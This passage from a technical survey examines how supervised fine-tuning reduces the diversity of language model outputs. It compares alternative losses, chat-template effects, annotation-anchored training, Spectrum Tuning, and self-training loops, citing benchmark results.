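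Klypa and Cherednichenko trained six models with each loss. The table gives their results for Mistral-12B after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Lower Self-BLEU and higher Distinct scores mean more variety, and quality scores range from 0 to 5.

| Loss | Short Stories: Self-BLEU, quality | Small Prompts: Self-BLEU, quality | NoveltyBench: Distinct, usefulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.5, 4.8 | 44.5, 4.2 | 6.6, 4.3 |
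| Focal loss | 16.8, 4.7 | 29.3, 4.1 | 7.4, 4.3 |
| GEM | 14.3, 4.6 | 27.7, 4.1 | 8.0, 4.5 |
| TOFU | 12.7, 4.6 | 21.2, 4.0 | 8.2, 4.4 |
| λ-PR | 3.7, 2.5 | 2.9, 2.0 | 9.5, 1.3 |

The order was nearly the same for the other five models. TOFU's lead over GEM is clear in Self-BLEU but only 0.1 to 0.3 in the Distinct score, so a large part of its extra variety may be in wording. GEM's lead over cross-entropy in the Distinct score is larger, at 1.0 to 1.6.

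λ-PR produced the most variety and the worst text. On Small Prompts its quality scores ranged from 2.0 to 2.6 across the six models, while cross-entropy scored 3.8 to 4.3. It also lowered Mistral's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 74.6% to 61.6%, whereas the other losses had little effect on factual accuracy. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested only the published λ-PR settings, though, and a loss with an adjustable balance might do better at another setting. They did tune focal loss and TOFU, on ARC and NoveltyBench, which gives those two a small advantage over GEM as well.

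### Protecting alternatives at selected tokens

GEM, focal loss and TOFU apply one formula everywhere, even though a closing bracket or the second half of a word has no good alternative. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, try to protect alternatives only where several exist. They add a penalty to cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log\pi_r + M\left(\pi_r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

$M$ is 1 at positions where the model's two most likely tokens have a low combined probability, and 0 elsewhere. The best setting applies the penalty to the 30% of positions where this combined probability is lowest.

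Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as drawing the reference's probability toward 0.5, but the combined loss has no minimum there. Differentiating it gives an upward push of $(1-\pi_r)^2(1+2\pi_r)$ on the reference's logit, which stays positive until the probability reaches 1. At 0.9 the push is 0.028, about the same as GEM's in the calculation above. Below 0.5, the penalty adds to the push toward the reference. At uncertain positions, SED-SFT therefore slows the rise of the reference's probability as it nears 1, and it leaves the rest of training almost unchanged.

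At each position, *LP-SFT* takes the base model's ten most likely tokens, removes the reference token, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. It rescales the probabilities that the model in training gives those same tokens, then adds the forward KL divergence between the two distributions to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the base model gives the reference token a probability of 0.2 and three alternatives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If training raises the reference to 0.9, LP-SFT steers the alternatives toward 0.05, 0.0375 and 0.0125. The first then remains four times as likely as the last, whereas cross-entropy alone tends to shrink that ratio.

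LP-SFT doesn't limit the reference's probability, so all the alternatives could in principle become very rare together. In practice, fewer became very rare with LP-SFT than with cross-entropy. Of the alternatives that had at least a 5% probability in the base model, between 3.7% and 13.3% fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback with cross-entropy, compared with between 0.8% and 1.8% with LP-SFT.

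On Qwen3-14B, LP-SFT raised MATH-500 pass@16 from 81.0% with cross-entropy to 87.6%, and pass@1 from 45.2% to 54.7%. The gain in both suggests that LP-SFT prevented forgetting as well as narrowing. The same model scored 69.5% on pass@1 before fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions, 51.6% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy, and 64.2% after LP-SFT. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were less favorable. LP-SFT improved pass@10 on one programming benchmark from 51.0% to 63.0%, but MATH-500 pass@16 fell from 45.8% to 42.0%. The paper suggests that a stronger base model has more reliable preferences to preserve.

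A third approach limits the model's confidence in a complete response instead of selecting tokens. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) estimated that confidence as the probability of the response a model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. After cross-entropy training on MATH, many of these probabilities were high, but only some of the confident answers were correct. When a confident answer is wrong, repeated sampling mostly produces the same wrong answer, which explains why pass@N for large N fell as training continued.

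The ideal amount of confidence depends on how many attempts a user will make. If a correct response has probability $P$, training for success within $N$ attempts means maximizing $\log(1-(1-P)^N)$. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{N P (1-P)^{N-1}}{1-(1-P)^N}.$$

For 16 attempts, the multiplier is close to 1 when $P$ is tiny, 0.40 when $P$ is 0.1, and about 0.0002 when $P$ is 0.5. Once the response is likely to appear within 16 attempts, training hardly raises its probability further. But for a 300-token solution with an average token probability of 0.98, $P$ is only 0.002, so the multiplier stays close to 1 and has almost no effect.

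### Good alternatives or noise?

Simply adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy produces noise. Li and colleagues tried this with a weight of 0.1, and the model inserted unrelated word fragments into a passage about Atlantis. The size of the vocabulary explains why. If a context has one reference token and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the combined loss is lowest when the reference has a probability of about 0.77 and all the other tokens share the remaining 0.23 equally. A real run wouldn't reach that minimum, but the loss doesn't favor plausible alternatives to the reference over fragments of computer code.

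GEM avoids this because it never raises the logit of any token except the reference. It also lowers the logits of unlikely tokens less than cross-entropy does, so it mostly preserves the alternatives the base model already had. However, GEM's optimal distribution is flatter than the data distribution, so any rare mistakes in the data also become more common.

The best evidence that GEM retains useful alternatives is its HumanEval result, where single-attempt accuracy stayed the same and pass@100 rose by 7 points. Random noise would not produce additional correct programs. The LP-SFT study, which also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with GEM, partly confirms the HumanEval result. GEM raised pass@10 on two programming benchmarks by 3 to 4 points over cross-entropy, but lowered MATH-500 pass@16 from 45.8% to 44.0%.

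A set of jokes from Klypa and Cherednichenko's models shows both effects. After cross-entropy training, Mistral-12B produced only a handful of different jokes and repeated one about a séance in four of ten attempts. After training with TOFU, it produced many more, including some good ones, but its outputs also included a misspelled punchline to the séance joke and the claim that firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

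### Would a higher temperature do as well?

Verine and colleagues analyze a simplified case and conclude that lowering the temperature can improve quality, but raising it often fails to widen coverage unless the model was trained for coverage. They also report that changing the loss gives a much better balance between quality and coverage than combining cross-entropy with temperature adjustments.

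The other evidence is weaker because the experiments did not search for the best temperature for cross-entropy. Li and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. If both losses had converged, GEM at 0.6 would match cross-entropy at 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, but no one tested that setting. They argue that a higher temperature makes nonsensical tokens more likely, but they did not measure how much it would reduce quality.

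Klypa and Cherednichenko's writing tests have the same problem, because they used temperature 1.0 for every loss. In mathematics they used 1.0 for cross-entropy and 0.3 for GEM and TOFU, because results for those two varied too much between runs at 1.0. With these settings, TOFU raised Qwen-2.5-Math-7B's pass@16 on GSM8K from 81.7% to 88.0%, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Because the temperatures also differed, it is unclear how much of either change came from the loss.

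Plotting quality against diversity at several temperatures would show whether GEM preserves diversity that adjusting the temperature of a cross-entropy model cannot restore. It does if the GEM curve lies above the cross-entropy curve. If the curves overlap, a team can keep cross-entropy and adjust the temperature.

### After reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues, and Klypa and Cherednichenko, expected models with more varied outputs to benefit more from reinforcement learning, but left testing this to future work. Chen and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples with each loss, then training every resulting model with the same reinforcement learning on 2,069 mathematics problems. The losses included DFT, which weights each token by the model's confidence in it. The accuracies below are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

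| SFT loss | Self-BLEU after SFT, Llama | Llama-3.2-3B: after SFT, after RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: after SFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3, 35.7 | 43.3, 56.0 |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4, 31.0 | 54.2, 55.4 |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6, 32.7 | 40.9, 55.5 |
| SED-SFT without selection | Not reported | 21.5, 35.1 | 42.2, 56.6 |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0, 37.7 | 42.3, 57.2 |

GEM gave more varied responses than cross-entropy but scored lower after reinforcement learning, by 3 points on Llama and half a point on Qwen, so its extra variety did not help here. DFT had the highest accuracy and the least variety after SFT but scored lowest on both models after reinforcement learning, so accuracy after SFT was also a poor predictor of the final score. SED-SFT combined high variety with almost no loss of accuracy, which may be why it scored highest.

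However, its advantage is fragile. On Llama, the final score was 37.7 when the penalty applied to 30% of positions, but 35.7 at both 20% and 50%, no better than cross-entropy, and 34.2 at 80%. Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen the setting on the same benchmarks they report, and they give a single result for each loss. The two-point advantage could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated with new random seeds.

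A team should try a temperature sweep on its existing cross-entropy checkpoint before changing the loss. If that adds too many errors, GEM is the simplest alternative, and LP-SFT is worth testing when the base model is strong and forgetting is also a concern. If reinforcement learning follows, the team can use the same pilot runs to choose both a checkpoint and a loss.

| Loss | How it preserves alternatives | Reported gain over cross-entropy | Cost or risk | Strength of the evidence |
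|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Sharpens the distribution used in the update, so the push fades sooner | HumanEval pass@100 up 7 points | Lower accuracy after reinforcement learning in one study | Several studies and models; no tuned-temperature comparison |
| Focal loss | Nearly stops once the reference is likely | Distinct score 6.6 to 7.4 on Mistral-12B | Slightly lower quality | One study, six models |
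| TOFU | Combines GEM and focal loss | Distinct score 6.6 to 8.2 on Mistral-12B | Slightly lower quality; lower single-attempt accuracy in some mathematics tests | One study, by its designers |
| λ-PR | Ignores references above a probability cutoff | Highest diversity scores | Severe loss of quality at the published settings | Two studies that disagree about its value |
| SED-SFT | Slows the push where the top two tokens have a low total | 1.2 and 2.1 points after reinforcement learning | Sensitive to its settings | One study, two models |
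| LP-SFT | Keeps the base model's proportions among its top ten tokens | MATH-500 pass@16 up 6.6 points on Qwen3-14B | One extra pass over the data; worse mathematics on Llama-3.1-8B | One study, several models |
| Limit on response confidence | Weakens training once a complete response is likely enough | Should prevent the fall in pass@N | Little effect on long responses | Overconfidence measured on MATH and AIME 2024 |

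## Changing the form of the training examples: chat templates and annotations

A team can also keep ordinary cross-entropy and change the text around each response. Most SFT examples use a chat template, whose markers stay the same while the requests vary. Because a training step has the most effect on similar contexts, patterns that many reference responses share, such as a common opening or kind of plot, can become associated with the markers. The model may then produce those patterns whenever the markers appear.

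### Removing the template at inference

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full chat template and as bare text. For the question-answering and story tasks, they drew ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 and measured embedding distance. Across all nine tasks, the bare requests produced more varied outputs in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task.

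On ROCStory, a story-completion dataset, removing the chat template doubled the distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.19 to 0.38. The distance also rose for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, from 0.39 to 0.56. That model was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so the effect does not depend on preference optimization.

For free generation, the researchers requested 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations, and calculated the entropy of the topics, places or titles. Llama's entropy for books rose from 1.5 to 4.0 without the template. If these are plain entropies in natural logarithms, the effective number of books rose from about 4 to 56. (The paper's formula would limit the score to 1, so the published figures can't be the normalized ones it describes.)

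Two intermediate formats helped identify which part of the template matters. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered only a little variety. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant recovered more, but still gave less variety than bare requests. A dialogue layout alone therefore seems enough to cause much of the narrowing.

Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but by much less with the template, so it did not undo the effect. Asking for creativity within the template also added little variety to stories. With a smaller Llama model, it raised the ROCStory distance from 0.20 to 0.23, while a bare request reached 0.38.

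### Training without the template

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the Tulu 3 SFT data in several formats. The first three columns of results are embedding distances on story-completion sets, and the last two are scores on GSM8K and IFEval.

| Format in training, then at inference | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template, chat template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
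| Chat template, bare request | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Bare request, bare request | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 43.6% | 31.4% |
| Chat template plus one-third unformatted text, chat template | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.407 | 39.7% | 31.8% |

The base model scored 26.2% on GSM8K and 18.0% on IFEval. The model trained with the template but prompted without it scored slightly lower on both. Omitting the template seems to have removed much of the effect of SFT, so some of the extra variety may come from responses that ignore the request. The researchers did not measure diversity separately for good responses.

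Training on bare requests avoided this loss of ability. On WritingPrompts it also gave 80% of the gain in variety from dropping the template at inference, but only 31% on ROCStory and 18% on Story Cloze. The paper describes the two approaches as equally diverse, which these results do not support. Choosing at random among several chat templates left story variety almost unchanged.

Training on bare requests is easy to try because it needs no new data. An assistant that holds long conversations would still need some way to mark who wrote each message.

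### Comparing a base model with a tuned one

These results matter for any comparison in which only the tuned model gets a chat template. Like *As a Language Model* (2026), Yun and colleagues tested tuned models with and without the template. But they reported no diversity scores for base models, so their results can't show how much of the diversity gap between base and tuned models is due to the template.

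*Mind the Gap* compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on story writing. The tuned models were less varied than their base models even on the same plain-text prompt, and adding the chat template reduced variety further in nearly every comparison. The format therefore accounts for only part of the gap. Most of the tuned models had also gone through preference optimization, and every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human story, which added some variety.

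The template can also make different models' outputs more alike. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, the river metaphor for time dominated the 43 models' responses. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave fourteen models the same kind of request, with and without templates. With templates, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver, but without them their metaphors also included mirrors, architects and currency.

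*LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their outputs, recommends omitting the chat template for a fairer comparison with base models. But a bare prompt matches the format a base model was trained on, not the one used in fine-tuning, so omitting the template isn't neutral either. Testing the tuned model with and without the template, and counting only good responses, gives a range for the effect of training.

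### Narrow data and larger models

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in what the references are about. They divide a response into a plan $z$, such as its topic and setting, and the text that carries out the plan:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x,z).$$

$R$ is the distribution of plans for prompt $x$, and $Q$ is the distribution of texts for a given plan. Developers want SFT to improve $Q$, but ordinary SFT also replaces the wide range of plans learned in pretraining with the narrower range in the fine-tuning data.

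They report that this worsens with scale, as *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) had found for many model families. Springer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as main character, location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropies of these labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking the models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories together, did not close the gap.

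These released models had gone through more than SFT, so the trend does not isolate the effect of SFT. Results from the researchers' own supervised-only models support the trend less strongly. After ordinary SFT, story entropy was 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 for models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. Entropy had fallen by 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68 from the base models, so the drop was larger in the two bigger models but did not grow steadily with size.

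They attribute this to larger models fitting the narrow data more closely. Models with a lower loss on held-out SFT data wrote less varied stories, and adding SFT examples reduced variety further. In Skobelev and colleagues' opinion surveys, by contrast, more data restored variety. More data moved the models toward their sources in both experiments, but the survey models mostly began narrower than their human sources, while the story models began broader than their fine-tuning data.

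A controlled experiment by Springer and colleagues supports this. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories written by GPT-4o-mini, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote about a wider variety of topics. This comes close to the causal test of inheritance, because the same teacher wrote all the stories and the training sets differed mainly in their range of topics.

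### Annotation-anchored training

Springer and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write down a plan before its response, and to protect its choice of plan during SFT. The method has three steps:

1. Before pretraining, the researchers split each document into passages at blank lines, and a language model writes a few tags for each passage, such as its topic, domain, entities, actions and location. The tags go in front of the passage. By training on this text, the new model learns to predict suitable tags from the preceding text, and then to write a passage that fits them.
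2. Before SFT, the same language model tags each reference response. The training text then consists of the prompt, the tags and the response, but only the response counts toward the loss. In 0.3% of examples, the tag names also count, though not their values, which keeps the format stable.
3. At inference, the model receives a prompt, samples a set of tags and then writes a response that fits them. The user sees only the response.

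In one example, the model produced the location "Baghdad" and the name "Mir Hussein", then wrote a story about that character.

Suppose 90% of the stories in an SFT dataset take place in a village, while the pretrained model sets its stories equally often in villages, cities and deserts. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to write village stories 90% of the time. If the location tags are excluded from the loss, SFT teaches the model to write a good story for a given location, without directly training it to choose villages. Its mix of locations can still shift, because the same weights predict both the tags and the responses.

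The researchers pretrained models of three sizes with and without tags, using the same total number of tokens, then fine-tuned them for one epoch on the Tulu 3 data. The table gives the average entropy of the story labels at temperature 1.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Base, pretraining with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
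| After annotation-anchored SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same anchored model, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The claim of six times less diversity collapse comes from the 2.5-billion-parameter model on this one task. Ordinary SFT lowered entropy by 1.68, while the anchored model finished 0.26 below the ordinary base model. The same ratio is 3.7 for the smallest model and 2.3 for the middle one. The method also produced more varied outputs on three sets of chat prompts. When GPT-5.4 judged the 2.5-billion-parameter models' stories, the anchored model still led, but by 0.71 instead of 1.42.

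The paper does not directly test instruction following, for example with IFEval. Anchored stories were more varied at a similar level of quality, which a judge model scored on coherence, relevance to the prompt and engagement. At the largest size, the anchored model's GSM8K accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 35.4% for ordinary SFT. Average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were also nearly equal, at 62.3% and 62.4%. But the anchored model scored 0.6 to 3 points lower on seven of the nine, and an 8-point gain on one set of yes-or-no questions offset those losses in the average.

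The main drawback is that the method changes pretraining. Tagging the corpus took about three days on eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model, although models of any size can reuse the tags. The tags also replace some ordinary text within a fixed training budget, and the model has to generate extra tokens before every response.

A team that starts from a downloaded base model cannot use the full method. Adding tags only at the SFT stage raised the 1-billion-parameter model's entropy to 7.06, an increase about 40% as large as the full method's. That run included the tags in the loss, so it does not show what excluding them could achieve.

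### Training on many answers to one description

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) further train an existing model on examples that each contain a task description followed by several answers from the same source, in random order. The answers might be one person's survey responses, poems from a collection or draws from a random number generator. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, computed only on the answers. For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones.

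The data cover more than 90 tasks, and training lasts one epoch. To measure diversity, the researchers drew 100 responses for each of 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, and counted the different valid ones. The table gives averages over models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
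| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the base model | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the instruction-tuned model | 33.4 | 45.2 |

The base models could already give many valid answers, but they needed examples to stay on task. Spectrum Tuning let them give varied answers from a task description alone. The format was not enough by itself, since the choice of training tasks also affected the score. With 3,900 training sequences in the same format, models trained on tasks with varied answers scored 21.8 when given only a description, while models trained on ordinary knowledge and skill tasks scored 12.7.

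Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are not full replacements for chat assistants. On general benchmarks, they performed about as well as base models and worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often missed requirements such as answering in five words. In a human evaluation of Gemma, Spectrum Tuning gave more distinct valid responses than the base or instruction-tuned model on one set of open-ended prompts, but did no better than the base model on another.

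### Conditioning on a method or a persona

Labels can also help a model use different methods on problems with checkable answers. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles that two search algorithms can solve. After ordinary SFT, a model tended to use one algorithm for nearly all its attempts at a given puzzle, even when the training data contained equal numbers of examples of each. The researchers either put a label for the algorithm before each training example or trained a separate model on each algorithm, and divided the attempts equally between the two algorithms.

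Suppose a model can try two algorithms on a puzzle, one that solves it on 20% of attempts and one that never does. If the model chooses the useful algorithm only 5% of the time, it has a 15% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Giving each algorithm eight attempts raises the chance to 83%.

Separate models improved pass@1024 on the puzzles by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one algorithm could reliably solve. In a mathematics test with Qwen2.5-7B and two teachers, conditioning on the teacher needed 256 samples to match ordinary SFT with 1,024. The gain is in coverage of correct answers and comes partly from dividing the attempts equally instead of leaving the split to the model.

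Labels do not always preserve variety. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Flow Regularization* that models fine-tuned to answer in different personas or tones can still produce outputs with very little variety. They attribute this to cross-entropy and add another training objective to counter it.

### Was the variety hidden or lost?

With the same weights, the anchored 2.5-billion-parameter model has an entropy of 8.30 when it writes tags first and 7.01 when it doesn't. Narrow outputs in one format therefore don't prove that a model has lost the ability to produce others. But this model was trained to keep its variety in the tags, so an ordinary SFT model may retain less.

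The instruction-tuned models in the Spectrum Tuning experiment are more typical. After training on only 38,800 sequences, they gave almost as many valid answers as models that had started from base weights. They had probably retained most of the alternative answers but learned not to give them, although the new training may have taught them some of that variety again.

Still, changing the format alone rarely restores all the lost variety. *Mind the Gap* found a gap on identical prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues did not recover useful variety in Olmo 3 by suppressing its reasoning. SFT changes the weights, but how much that change affects a response depends on the context. The format can therefore hide some of the variety, while some remains suppressed in every format the evaluator tries. To separate these two effects for SFT alone, an evaluator would need to test a base model and its supervised-only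 checkpoint with and without the template, then briefly retrain the checkpoint on varied answers to see which alternatives return.

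## Training repeatedly on a model's own selected outputs

A team can also use the same model as teacher and student. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the team samples $K$ responses to each prompt from the model, keeps those that pass a check (such as matching a known answer), runs ordinary SFT on them and repeats with the new model. Each round's training data come from the previous round's model, so small losses of variety can compound.

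### What a correctness check leaves unchanged

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.45 and by geometry with probability 0.15, and fails the other 40% of the time. A perfect check removes only the failures:

$$p_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}]}{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}.$$

The kept responses are 75% algebra and 25% geometry, the same ratio as before. A model that copied this distribution exactly would never fail, and further rounds would change nothing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

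Narrowing among correct answers must therefore come from elsewhere in the loop. One cause is keeping too few samples. If the team keeps $n$ correct responses and the next model copies their proportions exactly, the chance that two draws differ shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/n$ per round. With two equally common methods and four kept responses, this chance falls on average from 0.50 to 0.21 in three rounds. Chance imbalances accumulate until only one method remains, even though neither has an advantage. A neural network that generalizes across similar prompts should drift more slowly, because it learns from more than four relevant examples.

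Low sampling temperature has a more predictable effect. Suppose three answers are all correct, so the check rejects none of them, and the model perfectly copies samples drawn at temperature 0.7.

| Round | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 1.3 |

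The temperatures multiply, so three rounds at 0.7 have the same effect as sampling the original model once at 0.34.

Keeping only one "best" response can be far more damaging. If the team draws four samples from the starting model in the table and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, answer 1 makes up 97% of the training data after one round. Training on the majority answer from a large sample would remove the other two answers completely.

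The loop can also drop whole prompts from the training data. With four samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 60% of the time yields 2.4 kept responses on average. A prompt that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.2, a twelfth as many, and has no kept responses 81% of the time. Drawing 64 samples per prompt makes it likely that the harder prompt yields at least one kept response, but the easier prompt still supplies twelve times as many on average.

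### Tail narrowing on mathematics problems

STaR, introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, is the best-known early version of the loop. It trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer, and gives the model the answer as a hint when it fails. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, also trains a model on its own correct samples, but gives no hints. Both methods restart from the pretrained model in every round.

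In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) investigated why such loops stop improving after a few rounds. They trained four models on problems from the mathematics datasets AQuA, GSM8K and MATH. In the first round, they used SFT on the original solutions. In later rounds, they drew eight responses per problem at temperature 0.7, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them.

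The self-generated data contained fewer difficult problems than the original data, and the responses were shorter and more predictable to Llama3-8B. Ding and colleagues call the loss of rare and difficult material "tail narrowing". They say the imbalance grows with each round, but these comparisons are between self-generated data and the original solutions, not between successive rounds.

The remedy was to sample again on problems for which fewer than half the responses were correct. One version drew up to 128 samples. Others gave the model a hint, such as the final answer, a full solution, feedback from a larger model, or progressively more of the solution's opening steps. The table gives average accuracy on the three datasets. Coverage, in brackets, is the share of training problems for which sampling produced a correct response.

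| Model | SFT on original solutions | Plain loop | Up to 128 samples on hard problems | Opening steps as hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.0 | 21.5 (53%) | 23.8 (81%) | 25.9 (82%) |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3 | 36.9 (69%) | 37.6 (89%) | 41.6 (90%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 (80%) | 52.4 (92%) | 55.0 (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 25.2 (62%) | 28.3 (85%) | 31.2 (87%) |

The plain loop lowered accuracy in two of the four models. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.1% on the easier GSM8K problems but fell from 15.0% to 11.7% on MATH, which would be expected if hard problems had dropped out of the training data. The other three models did not show this pattern. Two improved on MATH, and Mistral-7B got worse on all three datasets.

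Hints worked better than extra sampling and required fewer samples. For Llama3-8B, the loop with opening steps drew 320,000 samples, about a quarter as many as the 128-sample version. Better coverage can't explain the whole gain, since the two methods solved almost the same share of problems. Giving Llama3-8B only the final answer raised coverage to 98.5%, but accuracy reached just 38.7%. The opening steps came from the original solutions, so they also added reasoning from outside the loop.

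In a simpler test, Ding and colleagues added the original solution to the training data whenever no sample was correct. This improved accuracy for every number of samples they tried, which suggests that the missing problems matter. Because they measured accuracy and coverage throughout, their results show that the models could solve fewer problems, but not how many different solutions each model could give.

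*Better, Faster* (2026) found that the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical exam questions similarly rose and then fell over five rounds of STaR or ReST-EM. With a method that collected more difficult samples, accuracy kept rising, though by less each round.

A team that tracks only single-attempt accuracy can miss the decline. *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 study unrelated to the story-writing paper of the same name, ran repeated rounds of self-improvement with Qwen-1.5 models. On both GSM8K and MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose from round to round when $k$ was small and fell when $k$ was large.

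### Improvement by sharpening

A training loop without an answer key adds no outside information, so any improvement in the model needs another explanation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it as sharpening. They assume that models are often better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. A model can therefore score its own samples, and training can move probability toward the responses it scores highest.

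The simplest score is the log-probability the starting model gives to the complete response. In the supervised version, the team draws $N$ samples per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the model on it. This saves computation later because the new model produces in one sample what previously required $N$ samples and a comparison.

A version based on reinforcement learning makes the effect on diversity explicit. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal solution is

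$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_0(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This amounts to lowering the temperature on complete responses. If $\beta$ is 1, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches 0, only the most probable response survives.

Sharpening helps when probable responses tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Mini generally gave correct responses on MATH higher probabilities than incorrect ones. They also found that keeping the most probable of 50 sampled responses often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step, across seven models and six tasks. The guarantee for the supervised version requires the starting model to give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. A reinforcement-learning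 version can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring other responses.

In this account, loss of variety is the intended result, because a perfectly sharpened model gives effectively one response per prompt. When a prompt has several equally good answers, the model's own probabilities are a poor reason to discard all but one.

### Self-distillation from correct demonstrations

Some newer methods apply on-policy distillation with a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives the prompt and, as a demonstration, one of the model's own correct responses. The student receives only the prompt and usually trains under reverse KL.

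Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that this can change the relative odds of correct methods, which a correctness check would preserve. In the example above, with 75% algebra and 25% geometry, algebra appears as the demonstration three times as often. If seeing a demonstration doubles the odds of the method it uses, averaging the teacher's log-probabilities over demonstrations raises the odds of algebra from 3 to 1 to $3\times 2^{0.75-0.25}$, or about 4.2 to 1. Both methods are correct, but the more common one gains because it is demonstrated more often. The proof covers a fixed teacher. If the teacher changes with the student, the advantage can grow with each update.

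They tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice science questions, comparing it with GRPO. The averages below cover three runs.

| Starting model | Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave better single answers than GRPO, but repeated attempts improved its results much less. Average token entropy on these questions was higher after self-distillation, which would have suggested a larger gain from repeated attempts.

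Multiple-choice answers are a poor measure of how varied a model's methods are, so the researchers also built a task where a model finds a path through a graph. Each route passes through nodes of one category, such as birds or fruits, and several routes reach the target. Over 64 attempts per graph, the self-distilled Qwen3-1.7B model used the fewest categories. It failed almost completely when some of the usual routes were blocked. Supplying correct demonstrations from more varied models did not solve the problem, so diverse data alone may not be enough when the training signal favors responses that resemble the demonstration.

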